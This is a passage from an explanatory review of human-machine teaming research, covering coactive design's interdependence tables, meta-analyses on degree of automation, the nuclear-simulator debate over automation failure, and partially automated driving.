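A designer who removes the request may expect the rest of the controller's job to stay the same. Researchers call this the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a human activity without otherwise affecting the system.

The belief came naturally to a field that began by dividing tasks between people and machines. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, researchers during and just after the Second World War listed the general strengths and weaknesses of each, hoping to assign every function in a system to whichever performed it better. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) quotes an old objection to this approach from the organisation theorists March, Simon and Guetzkow. They argued that if designers take the assignment of tasks literally, "problems of coordination are eliminated" in the plan but not in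 practice.

The undersea arm's nut-turning routine shows how those problems become new work that automation creates for people. The operator no longer has to turn the nut, but now has to teach the arm and watch for cases that the routine handles badly. If a loose nut snags on a cable, the routine will treat the resistance as a sign that the nut is still on the bolt, and the arm will keep turning. Somebody has to notice this and take over without having done any of the last few turns by hand.

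*Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* summarises the argument of Dekker and Woods, two critics of function allocation, that lists of levels of automation encourage the myth. A designer with such a list imagines a fixed workflow, replaces a person with a machine at selected steps, and expects less labour and fewer errors.

The research on the myth supports the modest conclusion that a larger or smaller role for automation *may* change the other activities in complex ways. These changes need not all be large. The myth also doesn't help a designer find the changes that matter, and Johnson and colleagues developed a method for doing that.

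### Capacity, dependence and interdependence

Coactive design takes interdependence, rather than the machine's independence, as its organising principle. Johnson and colleagues began with definitions because earlier writers on teams and coordination had relied heavily on the word "interdependence" but often left it undefined.

Capacity is all the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that a party needs to do an activity competently alone. For example, a robot that fetches a can of soda has to know where the refrigerator is, get there without hitting anything, open the door, recognise the right can and pick it up. It also needs enough battery charge and, if someone wants the soda within 30 seconds, enough speed.

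A party is dependent when it lacks some of the capacity an activity requires in a given context, and independent when it lacks none. Capacity is close to self-sufficiency and varies with circumstances. The soda robot may be independent in the morning but dependent in the afternoon, when its battery has run down.

Johnson and colleagues define interdependence as the complementary relationships that the parties to a joint activity use to manage their dependencies, whether these are strictly necessary (hard) or only opportunities to do better (soft). In their example of a train, the cargo car cannot move without the engine, and the engine has nowhere to put cargo without the car. The two are complementary because each supplies what the other lacks, and the coupling between them has to fit both. If there were no cargo to move, the engine could drive off by itself and the interdependence would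 disappear.

The train is an example of hard interdependence, because neither part can do the job alone. Soft interdependence arises when a party could manage alone but would do better with help, such as a colleague saying "I'm running late" or "Watch your step." Johnson and colleagues say that, in their experience, great teams often differ from good ones in how they manage soft interdependence. They offer no measurements, but this view explains why they would not let a designer stop once the machine can do the job alone.

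Every dependence relationship has a reason and a remedy, and the remedy can create a new dependence. For example, a blind person lacks the capacity to see where to walk, and a guide dog remedies this. But the person then needs a way to control where the dog goes, a need that exists only while they rely on the dog. Meeting that need may create another, and the substitution myth leaves out this chain of new needs.

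A relationship between human and machine can also arise from a rule. A robot may be able to open a door and still need permission to do it. Johnson and colleagues include permissions, prohibitions and delegated authority in interdependence, but use "dependence" only for a lack of capacity.

### Observability, predictability and directability

A remedy works only if the parties can see, anticipate and influence one another. Johnson and colleagues turn each of these abilities into a kind of design requirement. They find all three, under other names, in a field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2007) of a science team that worked remotely with a robot in a desert.

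**Observability** means that a party shows others the relevant parts of its status and of its knowledge of the team, the task and the surroundings, and can interpret the signals they send. In the desert study, the scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands. Stubbs and colleagues thought that watching would have given the scientists enough context to work out what had gone wrong.

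**Predictability** means that a party's actions are regular enough for others to rely on when they plan their own. In the desert, people repeatedly had difficulty understanding why the robot had made certain decisions. Agreements made in advance can help, as can a display that people have been trained to read.

**Directability** means that a party can influence what others do and be influenced by them. This includes giving orders and assigning roles, as well as offering suggestions and warnings. In some situations the desert scientists had no such influence, because only the robot could perform certain actions.

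Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little, and tell designers to provide enough of each quality to support the relationships they have chosen. The requirements apply to both human and machine. A robot that hands tools to a mechanic has to observe when the mechanic's hand is free, and the mechanic has to see which tool is coming.

### The method, step by step

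Designers repeat three processes in coactive design: identifying the interdependence, selecting and building mechanisms to support it, and evaluating how each change affects the rest of the system. They do most of the analysis in the first process, using the interdependence analysis table.

The designer first breaks the task into subtasks, as in any task analysis, then lists the capacities each subtask requires. These cover what somebody has to sense, interpret, decide and do, and one subtask may need several capacities.

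The next columns contain the alternative ways of assigning roles. In each alternative one party is the performer and the others are supporters. A team of one human and one robot has two alternatives, with the robot performing and the human supporting, or the reverse. (These alternatives can also serve as a list of the ways in which control might change during operation.)

The designer then gives every party a colour for every capacity. The same colour means different things in the two kinds of column.

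| Colour | For the performer | For a supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Help could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Help could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | The performer cannot do it without this help |
| Red | Has no capacity | Cannot help, so the performer must work independently |

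A robot that can navigate an office unaided is rated green as the performer. A robot that sometimes fails to recognise a coffee mug is yellow, one that can lift 50 pounds is orange if the load may be heavier, and one that has no means of opening a door is red. A human who can point out the mug is rated yellow as a supporter, and a human who takes one end of a heavy load is orange. A robot that can find the shortest route much faster than a person is green as that person's supporter.

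The analyst then compares the colours side by side. Any colour except green in the performer's column indicates a limitation, and any colour except red in a supporter's column indicates a possible relationship. Orange next to orange is hard interdependence, which the designer must support for this alternative to work. Green next to green is an opportunity that the designer may decline. Yellow next to red means that the performer is unreliable and nobody can help, so the engineers have to improve the performer or choose another.

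The designer's choice of which relationships to support determines the requirements, namely who must be able to observe what, who must be able to predict what, and how the parties must be able to direct each other.

Designers can usually choose among several mechanisms to satisfy a requirement, and some mechanisms satisfy more than one. A supervisor can use regular progress updates, for example, both to follow how the work is going and to know when it has finished. The main test is whether the mechanism is sufficient. Johnson and colleagues expect this stage to remain "more of an art than a science".

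After adding a mechanism, the designer checks the table again, because the mechanism may have changed what the parties need to observe, predict or direct elsewhere. It may also have created or removed relationships, as the guide dog did. Tests of human performance come after this check, once the interdependence in the design is acceptable.

### A robot asks about an obstacle

Johnson and colleagues work through an example from Fong's 2001 thesis on a robot vehicle that a person supervises remotely. Fong let the robot ask the person questions, such as "Are these rocks?" and "Can I drive through?" The robot can avoid obstacles, but it is not fully reliable at judging whether they are passable. In the table below, the person only answers questions, which determines the ratings in the top and bottom rows.

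| Required capacity | Robot as performer | Human as supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Sense the obstacle | Green | Red |
| Judge whether it is passable | Yellow | Yellow |
| Drive on or go around | Green | Red |

The middle row shows an opportunity, since the robot is unreliable and the human could make it more reliable. If the designer decides to support this, the design must meet three requirements. The robot must show the human the obstacle, because the human can see the ground only through the robot (observability). The human's judgement of the obstacle must change what the robot does next (directability). The human must also be able to count on the robot to ask before it starts across the rocks (predictability).

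Fong's mechanism was a handheld computer. When the robot was uncertain about an obstacle, the screen showed an image of it with a yes-or-no question, and the answer determined what the robot did. This interface satisfies all three requirements with one picture and two buttons. A live video feed on which the person draws a path could also satisfy them, but it would require more attention and bandwidth.

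To ask at the right moment, the robot must recognise when its own judgement is doubtful, and the small table leaves out this requirement. Suppose the robot meets 100 obstacles and would misjudge 10. It is uncertain about 20, including 6 of those 10. If the human answers all 20 questions correctly, the robot still makes 4 errors, all on obstacles it was confident about. A designer who follows the method should therefore add a row for recognising uncertainty, and in this example would rate the robot yellow.

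Fong's robot made the decision itself if the operator did not answer in time. The human's help is therefore optional, and the robot does not get stuck when the operator is busy. But if the operator misses a quarter of the questions, and the missed ones are typical, the robot will still make 1.5 of the 6 errors on average, bringing the total to 5.5. The operator now needs to know how much time is left to answer, and what the robot decided whenever the time ran out. A designer who thinks to ask about these needs should find both on a second pass through the table.

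### What the colours leave out

The colour scheme sets no threshold between green and yellow, so designers have to use their own judgement. A robot that recognises 99% of mugs and one that recognises 60% can both be yellow, although a person might reasonably ignore the first and would have to watch the second constantly. Designers could write percentages in the cells instead if they had test results, but they seldom have them early in a project.

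The ratings also depend on equipment that the designers have yet to choose. A remote operator can recognise an object only with a video link, so a cell may change from red to green once the designers add one. Johnson and colleagues accept this and say that the table has to evolve with the design. But these changes make the table hard to audit, because an outsider has to know which version of the equipment each colour refers to.

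The table's colours show only capacity. The 2014 definitions allow a relationship to exist because of a rule, yet a robot that can open a door but is not permitted to is still coloured green as the performer. The table therefore represents self-sufficiency well but self-directedness poorly, although the critics of levels of automation insisted on separating the two.

Centeio Jorge, Jonker (who also co-authored the 2014 method) and Tielman extend the table to fix this in *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* (2024). They rate each party on competence, willingness and external factors, which include permissions. They rate willingness separately to account for cases such as a person who will carry a light box alone, refuses to carry it with a robot, and accepts the robot's help with a heavy one. A table of capacities would rate the human as able to do all three. External factors cover actions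 a machine could perform but people have ruled out, such as holding a gun or deciding whether to save someone's life.

Johnson and Bradshaw had already added trust to the table in 2021. Centeio Jorge and colleagues object that this version considers only trust in the performer, and that a single rating for trust is difficult to assess and update. Their own version treats machines as agents with intentions, which many engineers would find odd for simple appliances. They tested it on a search and rescue scenario in two interviews with two participants each and a focus group of five experts. The participants thought it could help with decisions and team communication, but the sessions also revealed a trade-off between its usefulness and the effort it takes. An evaluation this small can show whether people understand the table, but not whether they design better systems with it.

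### Size and timing

The effort of rating grows quickly with the number of parties. If each of *n* parties takes a turn as performer while the others support, there are *n* alternatives with *n* columns each, so every required capacity needs *n*² ratings. A job with 20 subtasks and three capacities per subtask has 60 rows, and therefore needs 60*n*² ratings.

| Parties | Ratings per row | Ratings for 60 rows |
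|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 240 |
| 3 | 9 | 540 |
| 5 | 25 | 1,500 |

The number of combinations grows even faster. With only two alternatives for each of the 20 subtasks, there are 2²⁰ ways to complete the whole job, or just over a million. Nobody has to build or even examine them all, and Johnson and colleagues recommend the analysis partly because it helps concentrate effort where it is likely to be useful. But the designer then needs some other way to decide which rows to examine.

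Rows also don't show timing conflicts, such as when a human could usefully support the work in either of two rows but can't help with both at once. Similarly, *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey of the field, argues that research on interdependence in general relies on static task boundaries, neglects how teams change, and lacks a mathematical foundation.

The Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, where Johnson and Bradshaw work, had by then started on both problems. *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022) introduces joint activity graphs, which describe shared work in a form that software can execute. A graph has five elements, (*J*, *s*, *I*, *O*, *B*). *J* is a set of smaller activities, each of which is also a graph. The synthesis function *s* specifies how their results combine into a result for the whole. *I* and *O* are the graph's inputs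 and outputs, and the bindings *B* specify how data flow between the parts.

Fong's robot would need a graph for passing an obstacle, with three smaller activities: taking a picture, judging it and driving. One binding would carry the picture from the first activity to the second, and another would carry the judgment from the second to the third. The synthesis function could require all three to succeed.

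The graph does not specify who does the judging. A separate program, the engine, handles that during operation, along with changes in team membership and communication between members. If the operator is busy, the robot can take over, and the bindings show that whoever judges needs the picture. The institute demonstrated the approach in games of capture-the-flag between teams of aerial and ground vehicles, which adapted to changes in the activity, the surroundings and the team. This approach answers the complaint about static boundaries more fully than a larger table could, but it requires specifying the work precisely enough for a computer to execute.

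Other researchers have tried to measure interdependence directly. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) defines it as a pair of actions by different agents, in which the effects that the earlier action adds are among the preconditions of the later one. In symbols, for an action *aⱼ* at one time and an action *aᵢ* at a later time,

add(*aⱼ*) ⊆ pre(*aᵢ*).

One of the test settings is a cooking game. If a cook puts an onion on the counter and a partner picks it up, the two actions form such a pair, because the partner could not have taken the onion before it was there. A pair counts as constructive if the object ends up in a state that the goal requires and does not return unchanged to where it started, as it would if the partner handed the onion back. These two conditions exclude pointless exchanges.

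Measurements of this kind show that a team's score can be a misleading indicator of cooperation, because agents can earn a high reward while hardly using each other's work. Working separately doesn't necessarily hurt the result, since two cooks who each make their own soup may feed everyone just as well. However, the measure misses most soft interdependence. For example, a warning that the floor is wet may prevent a fall, but it isn't a precondition for walking across the floor.

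### Whether the analysis predicts anything

Johnson and colleagues wrote in 2011 that interdependence offers "a great deal of predictive power". Their examples mostly concern structure. From the table for level 6, a designer can work out that removing the request for a selection also removes a point at which the human directs the work. This deduction is useful, and a level of automation would not have supported it, but it can be no more complete than the designer's own list of needs.

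The claim that the analysis predicts performance is stronger. To support it, someone would have to fill in the tables for several designs, use them to predict which design people will use faster or with fewer errors, and then run the trials. It would also help to compare designers who use the table with designers who work on the same problem without it. A team that used coactive design won the first round of a major robotics competition, but its success could also be due to its programmers and operators. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have invented the same mechanisms without the method. They claim that the method is repeatable and provides criteria for judging a mechanism.

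Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can deduce from general data how people will perform in a reasonably complex system. They think complex technology differs in kind from simple technology, with behaviour that emerges only when the parts work together. They aimed this argument at levels of automation, but it is a reason to expect little from any forecast, including one based on an interdependence table. Johnson and colleagues partly accept the argument in practice, since their method has designers check again after every change.

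Some designers have considered coactive design and returned to levels of automation. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* describes how designers looked for the best division of work in a system that extracts information from written ideas. They wanted high quality with little human effort. They judged that coactive design and several similar approaches gave no clear guidance, so they built their own seven-stage method on the four-stage model of 2000. Their criticism seems too harsh for the 2014 version of coactive design, which has clear steps and a worked example. But they needed a manageable set of configurations to compare by experiment, and levels provided one, while an interdependence table lists many alternatives without a measure for choosing between them.

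*Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025), a position paper that favours coactive design, says the approach is complex to implement in practice because it needs sophisticated models of shared context and real-time coordination. Engineers still use it. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes software with which expert operators write and supervise a humanoid robot's behaviours, and names coactive design as the direct motivation for both of the software's interfaces. The operators develop, debug and adapt these behaviours on real hardware, so they need to see what the robot is about to do and be able to change it.

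### The word "teammate"

Since Shneiderman objected to calling machines teammates, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, have reported a further criticism, that the language of collaboration can hide the human labour behind AI systems and give machines credit that belongs to people. They add that calling an AI system a teammate does not establish that people and the system will perform well together. In research they cite, combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and benefits were more likely when people could rely on the AI appropriately.

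Researchers who accept the word "team" disagree about what it requires. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) compares definitions of human-AI teams with the teams in published experiments. The definitions emphasise interdependence, but the paper found no discussion of what interdependence means in practice. This overlooks the 2014 definitions and worked tables of interdependence, which suggests that they have spread little beyond robotics. If a team must also include an AI system that has unique capabilities and that people regard as a teammate, many of the experiments did not study teams.

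*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) uses questionnaires to measure how cooperative people find an AI partner. The questionnaires draw on joint activity theory, which also underlies coactive design. The paper uses an earlier list by Bradshaw, Feltovich and Johnson of eight characteristics of a good partner, including observability, directability and knowing one's own limitations. Questionnaires can show that people find a machine hard to understand or direct. They are weaker evidence that people can control it, because a person may feel in charge of a machine that would not respond in an emergency. Finding that out requires testing the stop button.

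The method does not need the metaphor of machines as colleagues. An engine and a cargo car fully meet the 2014 definition of interdependence, and nobody would call them colleagues. The metaphor does cause a problem with obligation. In 2011 Johnson and colleagues described participants in joint activity as sharing an obligation to coordinate and giving up some autonomy for the group's goals. A person can have such an obligation to others, but Bradshaw and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the 2011 essay, hold that only people can be responsible for consequences. If so, the machine's share of the obligation belongs to whoever designs and operates it, and a specification should name them.

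Jamieson and Skraaning welcome the teamwork metaphor as a response to research that considered only how high the level of automation should be, but they warn against relying on teamwork alone. An interdependence table illustrates the risk, because it can show that an operator is able to see what a machine is doing, anticipate its next step and stop it, even though the operator may be too tired to do any of these things.

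## Experiments on whether the level of automation predicts performance

Any description of how a person and a machine divide the work, whether a table or a number, has to fit how people perform. If one position on a scale were enough, it should predict how well people do while the machine works and how well they cope when the machine fails.

Degree of automation is a ranking that rises with later stages and higher levels. According to the routine-failure trade-off, a higher degree should improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works. It should also lower situation awareness and make performance worse after a failure. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, give the example of a system that helps surgeons keep their bearings during an operation. A more automated version should make surgeons faster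 and more accurate when it is right, but do more harm when it is wrong.

### Eighteen experiments combined

Three of these four researchers had worked on the main test of the trade-off, a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation in tasks such as process control and aviation.

The experimenters had measured performance in different ways, such as the time to identify a fault or the accuracy of decisions, and few had reported how large their effects were. The analysts therefore ranked the conditions within each experiment twice, first by degree of automation and then by performance. They ranked manual work as 0 for automation, and they treated two conditions as tied for performance unless they differed significantly.

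Kendall's tau measures how far two such rankings agree. It compares every pair of conditions and runs from 1, when the two rankings have the same order, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. The version that allows for ties is

τ = (*C* − *D*) / √((*N* − *T*₁)(*N* − *T*₂)),

where *N* is the number of pairs, *C* the number in the same order in both rankings, *D* the number in opposite orders, and *T*₁ and *T*₂ the numbers of tied pairs in each ranking. Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and people perform significantly better with the highest than with the other two, which do not differ. Then *N* is 3, *C* is 2, *D* is 0, and one pair is tied in the performance ranking, so tau is 2/√6, or about 0.82.

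This method doesn't account for the size of an effect. Saving a second counts as much as saving a minute if both differences are significant, and a real difference counts as a tie if the experiment was too small to detect it. Because the ranking includes manual work, part of a positive tau may also come from having any automation at all rather than more of it.

The analysts averaged the taus for each outcome and tested whether the average differed from zero in the predicted direction.

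| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | Below 0.001 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 as printed |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The result for routine performance is solid, since only one of the 16 experiments had a negative tau and three had a tau of zero. The evidence of harm after a breakdown is weaker, with negative taus in five of nine experiments. The result for situation awareness is only just significant at the usual 5% level, and two of the 11 experiments found that awareness rose with automation. The workload result is weaker than reported, because the printed test statistic of −1.28 corresponds, for 12 experiments, to a probability of about 0.11, twice the printed figure.

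The meta-analysis covers only comparisons in which one system was clearly more automated than the other, so it provides no evidence about the many pairs that have no clear order. None of its 18 experiments compared a system that had a higher level of automation at an earlier stage with one that had a lower level at a later stage. The analysts said that nobody could rank such a pair without a finer measure than theirs, and they doubted that anyone could construct one.

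### Where the harm begins

The analysts also looked for a point at which the trade-off becomes steeper. Six experiments compared degrees of automation on either side of the line between analysing information and selecting an action. Their average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, far below the −0.34 for all the experiments that measured it. The analysts concluded that people become much more vulnerable once a machine chooses the action for them. They advised designers who worry about breakdowns to keep operators involved in deciding and acting.

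The explanation is plausible because people tend to better remember what they have worked out for themselves. But the −0.90 comes from only two experiments, with taus of −0.82 and −1, because the other four did not measure performance after a breakdown. The teams that ran the two experiments overlapped, and each included two of the analysts. The boundary is therefore worth testing in another laboratory, but it is a weak basis for a design rule.

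Some earlier research had suggested that medium levels of automation are best because they keep people involved. The meta-analysis did not support this as a general rule, since each increase in the degree of automation seemed to bring both a benefit and a risk. Individual experiments do sometimes favour medium levels. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but left them to release the weapon than when the computer did everything. Hall and colleagues (2023) tested computer-based procedures for nuclear operators, which range from a copy of the paper instructions on a screen to versions with more digital functions. They found some performance benefits for procedures that displayed plant indicators but had no built-in controls.

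Each result is useful to a designer who faces the same choice, but together they don't support a general rule about the middle of the scale, because the middle level was different in each experiment. In one, a pilot had the final say over a weapon. In the other, the operator had a screen without control buttons.

### Students and professionals

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. In 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning looked at the other four separately and found little sign of the overall pattern.

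| Participants and task | Routine performance | After a breakdown | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel new to the task, routing drones | −0.82 | No data | 0 |
| Military personnel, scheduling several drones | 0 | No data | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers, detecting conflicts between aircraft | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots, in a full simulator | 1 | No data | No data |

The average tau for routine performance is 0.05 in these four experiments, compared with 0.66 in the 12 student experiments that measured it. Only one experiment with professionals measured performance after a breakdown, the half of the trade-off that matters most for safety, and its tau is zero.

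A zero here means that the experimenters found no significant difference, which can easily happen with few participants. The drone-routing experiment had six participants, and the scheduling experiment had three in each condition. In both of these and in the experiment with controllers, performance tended to be worse with more automation when conditions were difficult or the automation was unreliable, though not significantly. The table therefore shows that little was known about professionals in 2014, and it is poor evidence that they are immune to the trade-off.

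### A test with nuclear operators

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied eight crews of three licensed operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant, which reproduces the working of the whole plant. The crews carried out plant procedures by hand and with three degrees of automation in a computerised procedure system.

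In each scenario, the crew began with a periodic test of the pressure relief system, which took about 30 minutes and involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One of these valves failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The automated procedure could not continue because the conditions for its next step were not met. The right response was to close a separate block valve.

The crew then faced a disturbance, such as a leak or a failed pump, that brought the relief system back into use. An automatic reactor shutdown later activated it again. Each time, the operators had to remember or rediscover the stuck valve and close the block valve quickly, or the plant would lose coolant. The valve and the disturbance varied between scenarios, and the experimenters randomly assigned the variants to the four conditions.

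Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. The effect was significant (*p* = 0.01) and accounted for about 30% of the variation in the scores. The expected reduction in workload and the expected decline in performance after the failure did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers of complex systems should be cautious about predictions based on simple tasks.

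### The objections to the test

Wickens and colleagues welcomed an experiment with real operators but raised five objections to its conclusion. Jamieson and Skraaning answered them in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) without softening their position. Several of the objections came up again in 2024 and received further replies.

One objection is that eight crews may be too few to detect a difference in performance after the failure. In a simple comparison of two conditions, eight crews give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences between crews. An effect of 0.8 is conventionally considered large, so the experiment could easily have missed a decline that mattered.

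Jamieson and Skraaning conceded that their statistical power may have been somewhat low. They added two scenarios from the same series of experiments and again found no effect on response time (*p* = 0.78) or task performance (*p* = 0.70), with a calculated power of 94%. This result makes a large effect unlikely in their simulator, but it doesn't rule out a small one, because a power calculation assumes an effect of a certain size. Even a small delay can matter in a plant that is losing coolant.

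Wickens and colleagues also object that the experiment did not measure routine performance. The trade-off predicts that as automation increases, routine performance improves and performance after a failure declines, and comparing these two trends requires data on both. The objection is correct but limited, because if performance after a failure does not decline, that part of the prediction is wrong regardless of how routine performance changes.

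The finding on situation awareness depends on an unusual questionnaire. After each scenario, operators rated how important each of eight process parameters had been, and the experimenters scored how closely these ratings matched those of experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Researchers more commonly freeze the simulation and ask operators about the plant's current state. Because operators answered the questionnaire at the end, their ratings may also reflect what they had worked out by then rather than what they knew when the valve stuck.

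Jamieson and Skraaning replied that freezing a realistic simulation disrupts the work, and that experienced operators keep track of such events as they work. They also noted that the 2014 meta-analysis had itself accepted indirect signs of awareness, such as failing to notice a wrong recommendation. Their complaint about double standards is fair, but their questionnaire still didn't measure what operators knew at the critical moment. The rise in situation awareness is better described as a rise in agreement with experts about what mattered.

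Unlike the performance measures, the operators' own ratings got worse as the degree of automation increased. They felt more cut off from the process and thought they worked less well with the automation. Wickens and colleagues thought that these ratings deserved more weight because the questions addressed the issue most directly. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that unfamiliar equipment or a dislike of automation could explain the ratings, and that the trade-off doesn't include any prediction about feelings. The ratings can't show that crews performed worse, but they do suggest a drawback that the performance measures were too coarse to detect, or that the crews made up for with extra effort.

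Other critics suspected that the crews were no longer surprised after their first scenario, since every scenario contained a stuck valve. People often miss the first failure of an automated system and catch later ones. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the solution was far from obvious to the crews. Some crews never found it, and the time the others took varied a good deal. This variation shows that the task had not become trivial, but a crew that expects trouble still differs from one that has had years of uneventful service.

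### What counts as a failure of automation

The remaining objection of Wickens and colleagues is that the trade-off applies when the support system itself breaks down or gives bad advice. In the simulator, a valve in the plant stuck while the computerised procedures kept working as designed. If a system that helps people manage faults does not itself fail, automating it further might well improve how they handle a fault.

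The dispute between the two sides came close to being about how to define automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that definitions of failure have been either too narrow or too broad for testing predictions, and they use three aviation events to challenge the narrow definition. In the clear case of the Boeing 737 MAX, a faulty sensor fed wrong data to flight-control software, which then worked as designed. Under the narrow definition, the automation did not fail, even though the pilots had to fight it.

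Skraaning and Jamieson distinguish elementary failures, such as a programming error or a loss of power, from systemic ones, in which the automation works as designed but on bad data or outside the conditions it was designed for. They also include breakdowns in the interaction between people and automation, such as when the display does not make clear which mode the machine has entered. The stuck valve fits the systemic category because a fault elsewhere stopped the automated procedure.

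The journal that published the article invited commentaries, and 15 appeared. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, propose a complementary classification based on the distinction between skilled routine, rule-following and reasoning from knowledge. They also note that operators care about whether they still have the function, so any fault that takes it away looks to them like a failure of the automation. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) focuses instead on the display. Flight crews need to know what the automation is doing both when it fails and when it performs as designed, and in several aviation cases they did not know.

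*Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Chiou, 2024) discusses the limits of the concept of automation failure as people draw the boundaries of a system more widely, and describes benefits of having several definitions. Having several is sensible for accident investigation, where different investigators ask different questions, but it is a problem for testing a prediction about failures. A researcher who can choose the definition after seeing the results can always make them support or contradict the prediction.

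Jamieson and Skraaning changed how they classified the nuclear experiment. When they previewed it in 2018, they listed its null result under routine performance and left the column for performance after a breakdown empty. By 2020 they treated the stuck valve as the failure and said the experiment had no routine measure. Their 2018 classification is close to what Wickens and colleagues say the experiment measured.

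Still, a trade-off that covers only breakdowns of the support system would be of little use to the designers of an aircraft like the 737 MAX. Systemic failures are also rare in experiments. Reviewers who classified the failures in driving research, starting from 164 studies, found only two studies that used a systemic one. Most of the evidence therefore concerns a different kind of failure from those in some of the best-known accidents.

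The defenders can still claim that more automation improves routine performance in tasks that students learn in a few hours, and that it probably makes a sudden breakdown harder to handle. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that nobody has shown this pattern reliably among professionals doing realistic work. Their experiment is much weaker evidence that the pattern is absent among such professionals, because it used few crews and did not measure routine performance, and because there is a dispute over the failure.

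In one list of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, 58% involved crews who had lost situation awareness. This shows that trained pilots can lose it when they use automation, but not that they lose it more often at a higher degree of automation. Testing that would also require a count of the flights at each degree that ended safely.

Supporters of the trade-off add that it describes probabilities, so a few contrary experiments cannot refute it. That is true, but a designer then needs to know how much the risk rises and in which conditions. Rank correlations don't measure how much it rises, and the conditions supporters cite, such as competing tasks, training and the clarity of the display, are not part of the degree of automation.

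### Partly automated driving

Driving studies offer more evidence from ordinary users. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants. The studies compared manual driving with SAE Level 2, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. About half took place on real roads and the rest in simulators.

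Unlike the 2014 meta-analysis, this one measured the size of effects. The table below shows the differences between Level 2 and manual driving in standard deviations. A positive number means that the measure was higher at Level 2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Outcome | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from the road and other driving-related areas | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
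| Doing other tasks, all studies | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Doing other tasks, simulators only | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Doing other tasks, real roads only | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

Drivers at Level 2 looked away from the road more. This is the most reliable result because Vasta and Biondi found no sign that journals had favoured studies with a significant difference, whereas they did find signs of this bias for workload and for doing other tasks while driving. The increase in other tasks comes mainly from three simulator samples, where nobody can be hurt. On real roads, the average increase was small and not significant.

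Workload did not change on average, even though a scale from human work to machine work should predict it better than any other outcome. One likely reason is that the driver exchanges the work of driving for the work of supervising a system that may make a mistake at any moment.

The average also combines measures that gave different results. Tests of how fast drivers responded to a signal suggested slightly more workload at Level 2 (0.13). Vasta and Biondi are cautious about this result because slow responses can also come from having too little to do. Physiological measures, such as heart rate and brain activity, showed no clear difference.

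When drivers had an additional task in both Level 2 and manual driving, they rated Level 2 as less demanding by 0.58. Without an additional task, their ratings did not differ significantly. A carmaker therefore can't predict from the SAE level alone whether its customers will find driving less demanding, because the level doesn't specify whether they will have another task.

In one of the studies, only drivers who had used such systems before felt less workload at Level 2. Drivers who are used to the automation may have more attention to spare and be more tempted to use a phone.

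This meta-analysis can't test whether the SAE levels are in the right order, because it covers only two points, and any two points form an order. Vasta and Biondi left out Level 3, partly because the driver's duties are so different at that level and partly because they found only one on-road study that compared it with manual driving. Extending the trend in glances from Level 2 to Level 3 would also be misleading, because looking away is dangerous at Level 2 but permitted at Level 3.

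In all but one of the studies, the experimenters told people which mode to use. In the exception, 30 drivers used the cars for six to eight weeks and could turn the automation on and off as they liked for part of that time. They did fewer other things while driving when they had this choice than when the experimenters told them to use Level 2 or when they had to drive manually. One study can't establish why, but this one suggests that people who choose when to automate behave differently from people who have a level chosen for them. This matters for any system whose level can change during operation.

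### Keeping the level the same

Most of these experiments change the level of automation and observe the effects on people. This can show that one version of a system works better than another, but not that the level caused the difference if other features changed with it. It also can't show that the level is a sufficient description of the automation, because that would require comparing systems that have the same level but differ in other ways.

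Suppose an experimenter builds four versions of an aid for air traffic controllers. Two recommend a course change and two carry it out. In each pair, one version displays its reasons and lets the controller intervene easily, and the other does neither. The invented figures below are the share of the aid's errors that controllers catch in time.

| | Without support for coordination | With support for coordination |
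|---|---|---|
| Recommends the course | 70% | 85% |
| Carries out the course | 50% | 80% |

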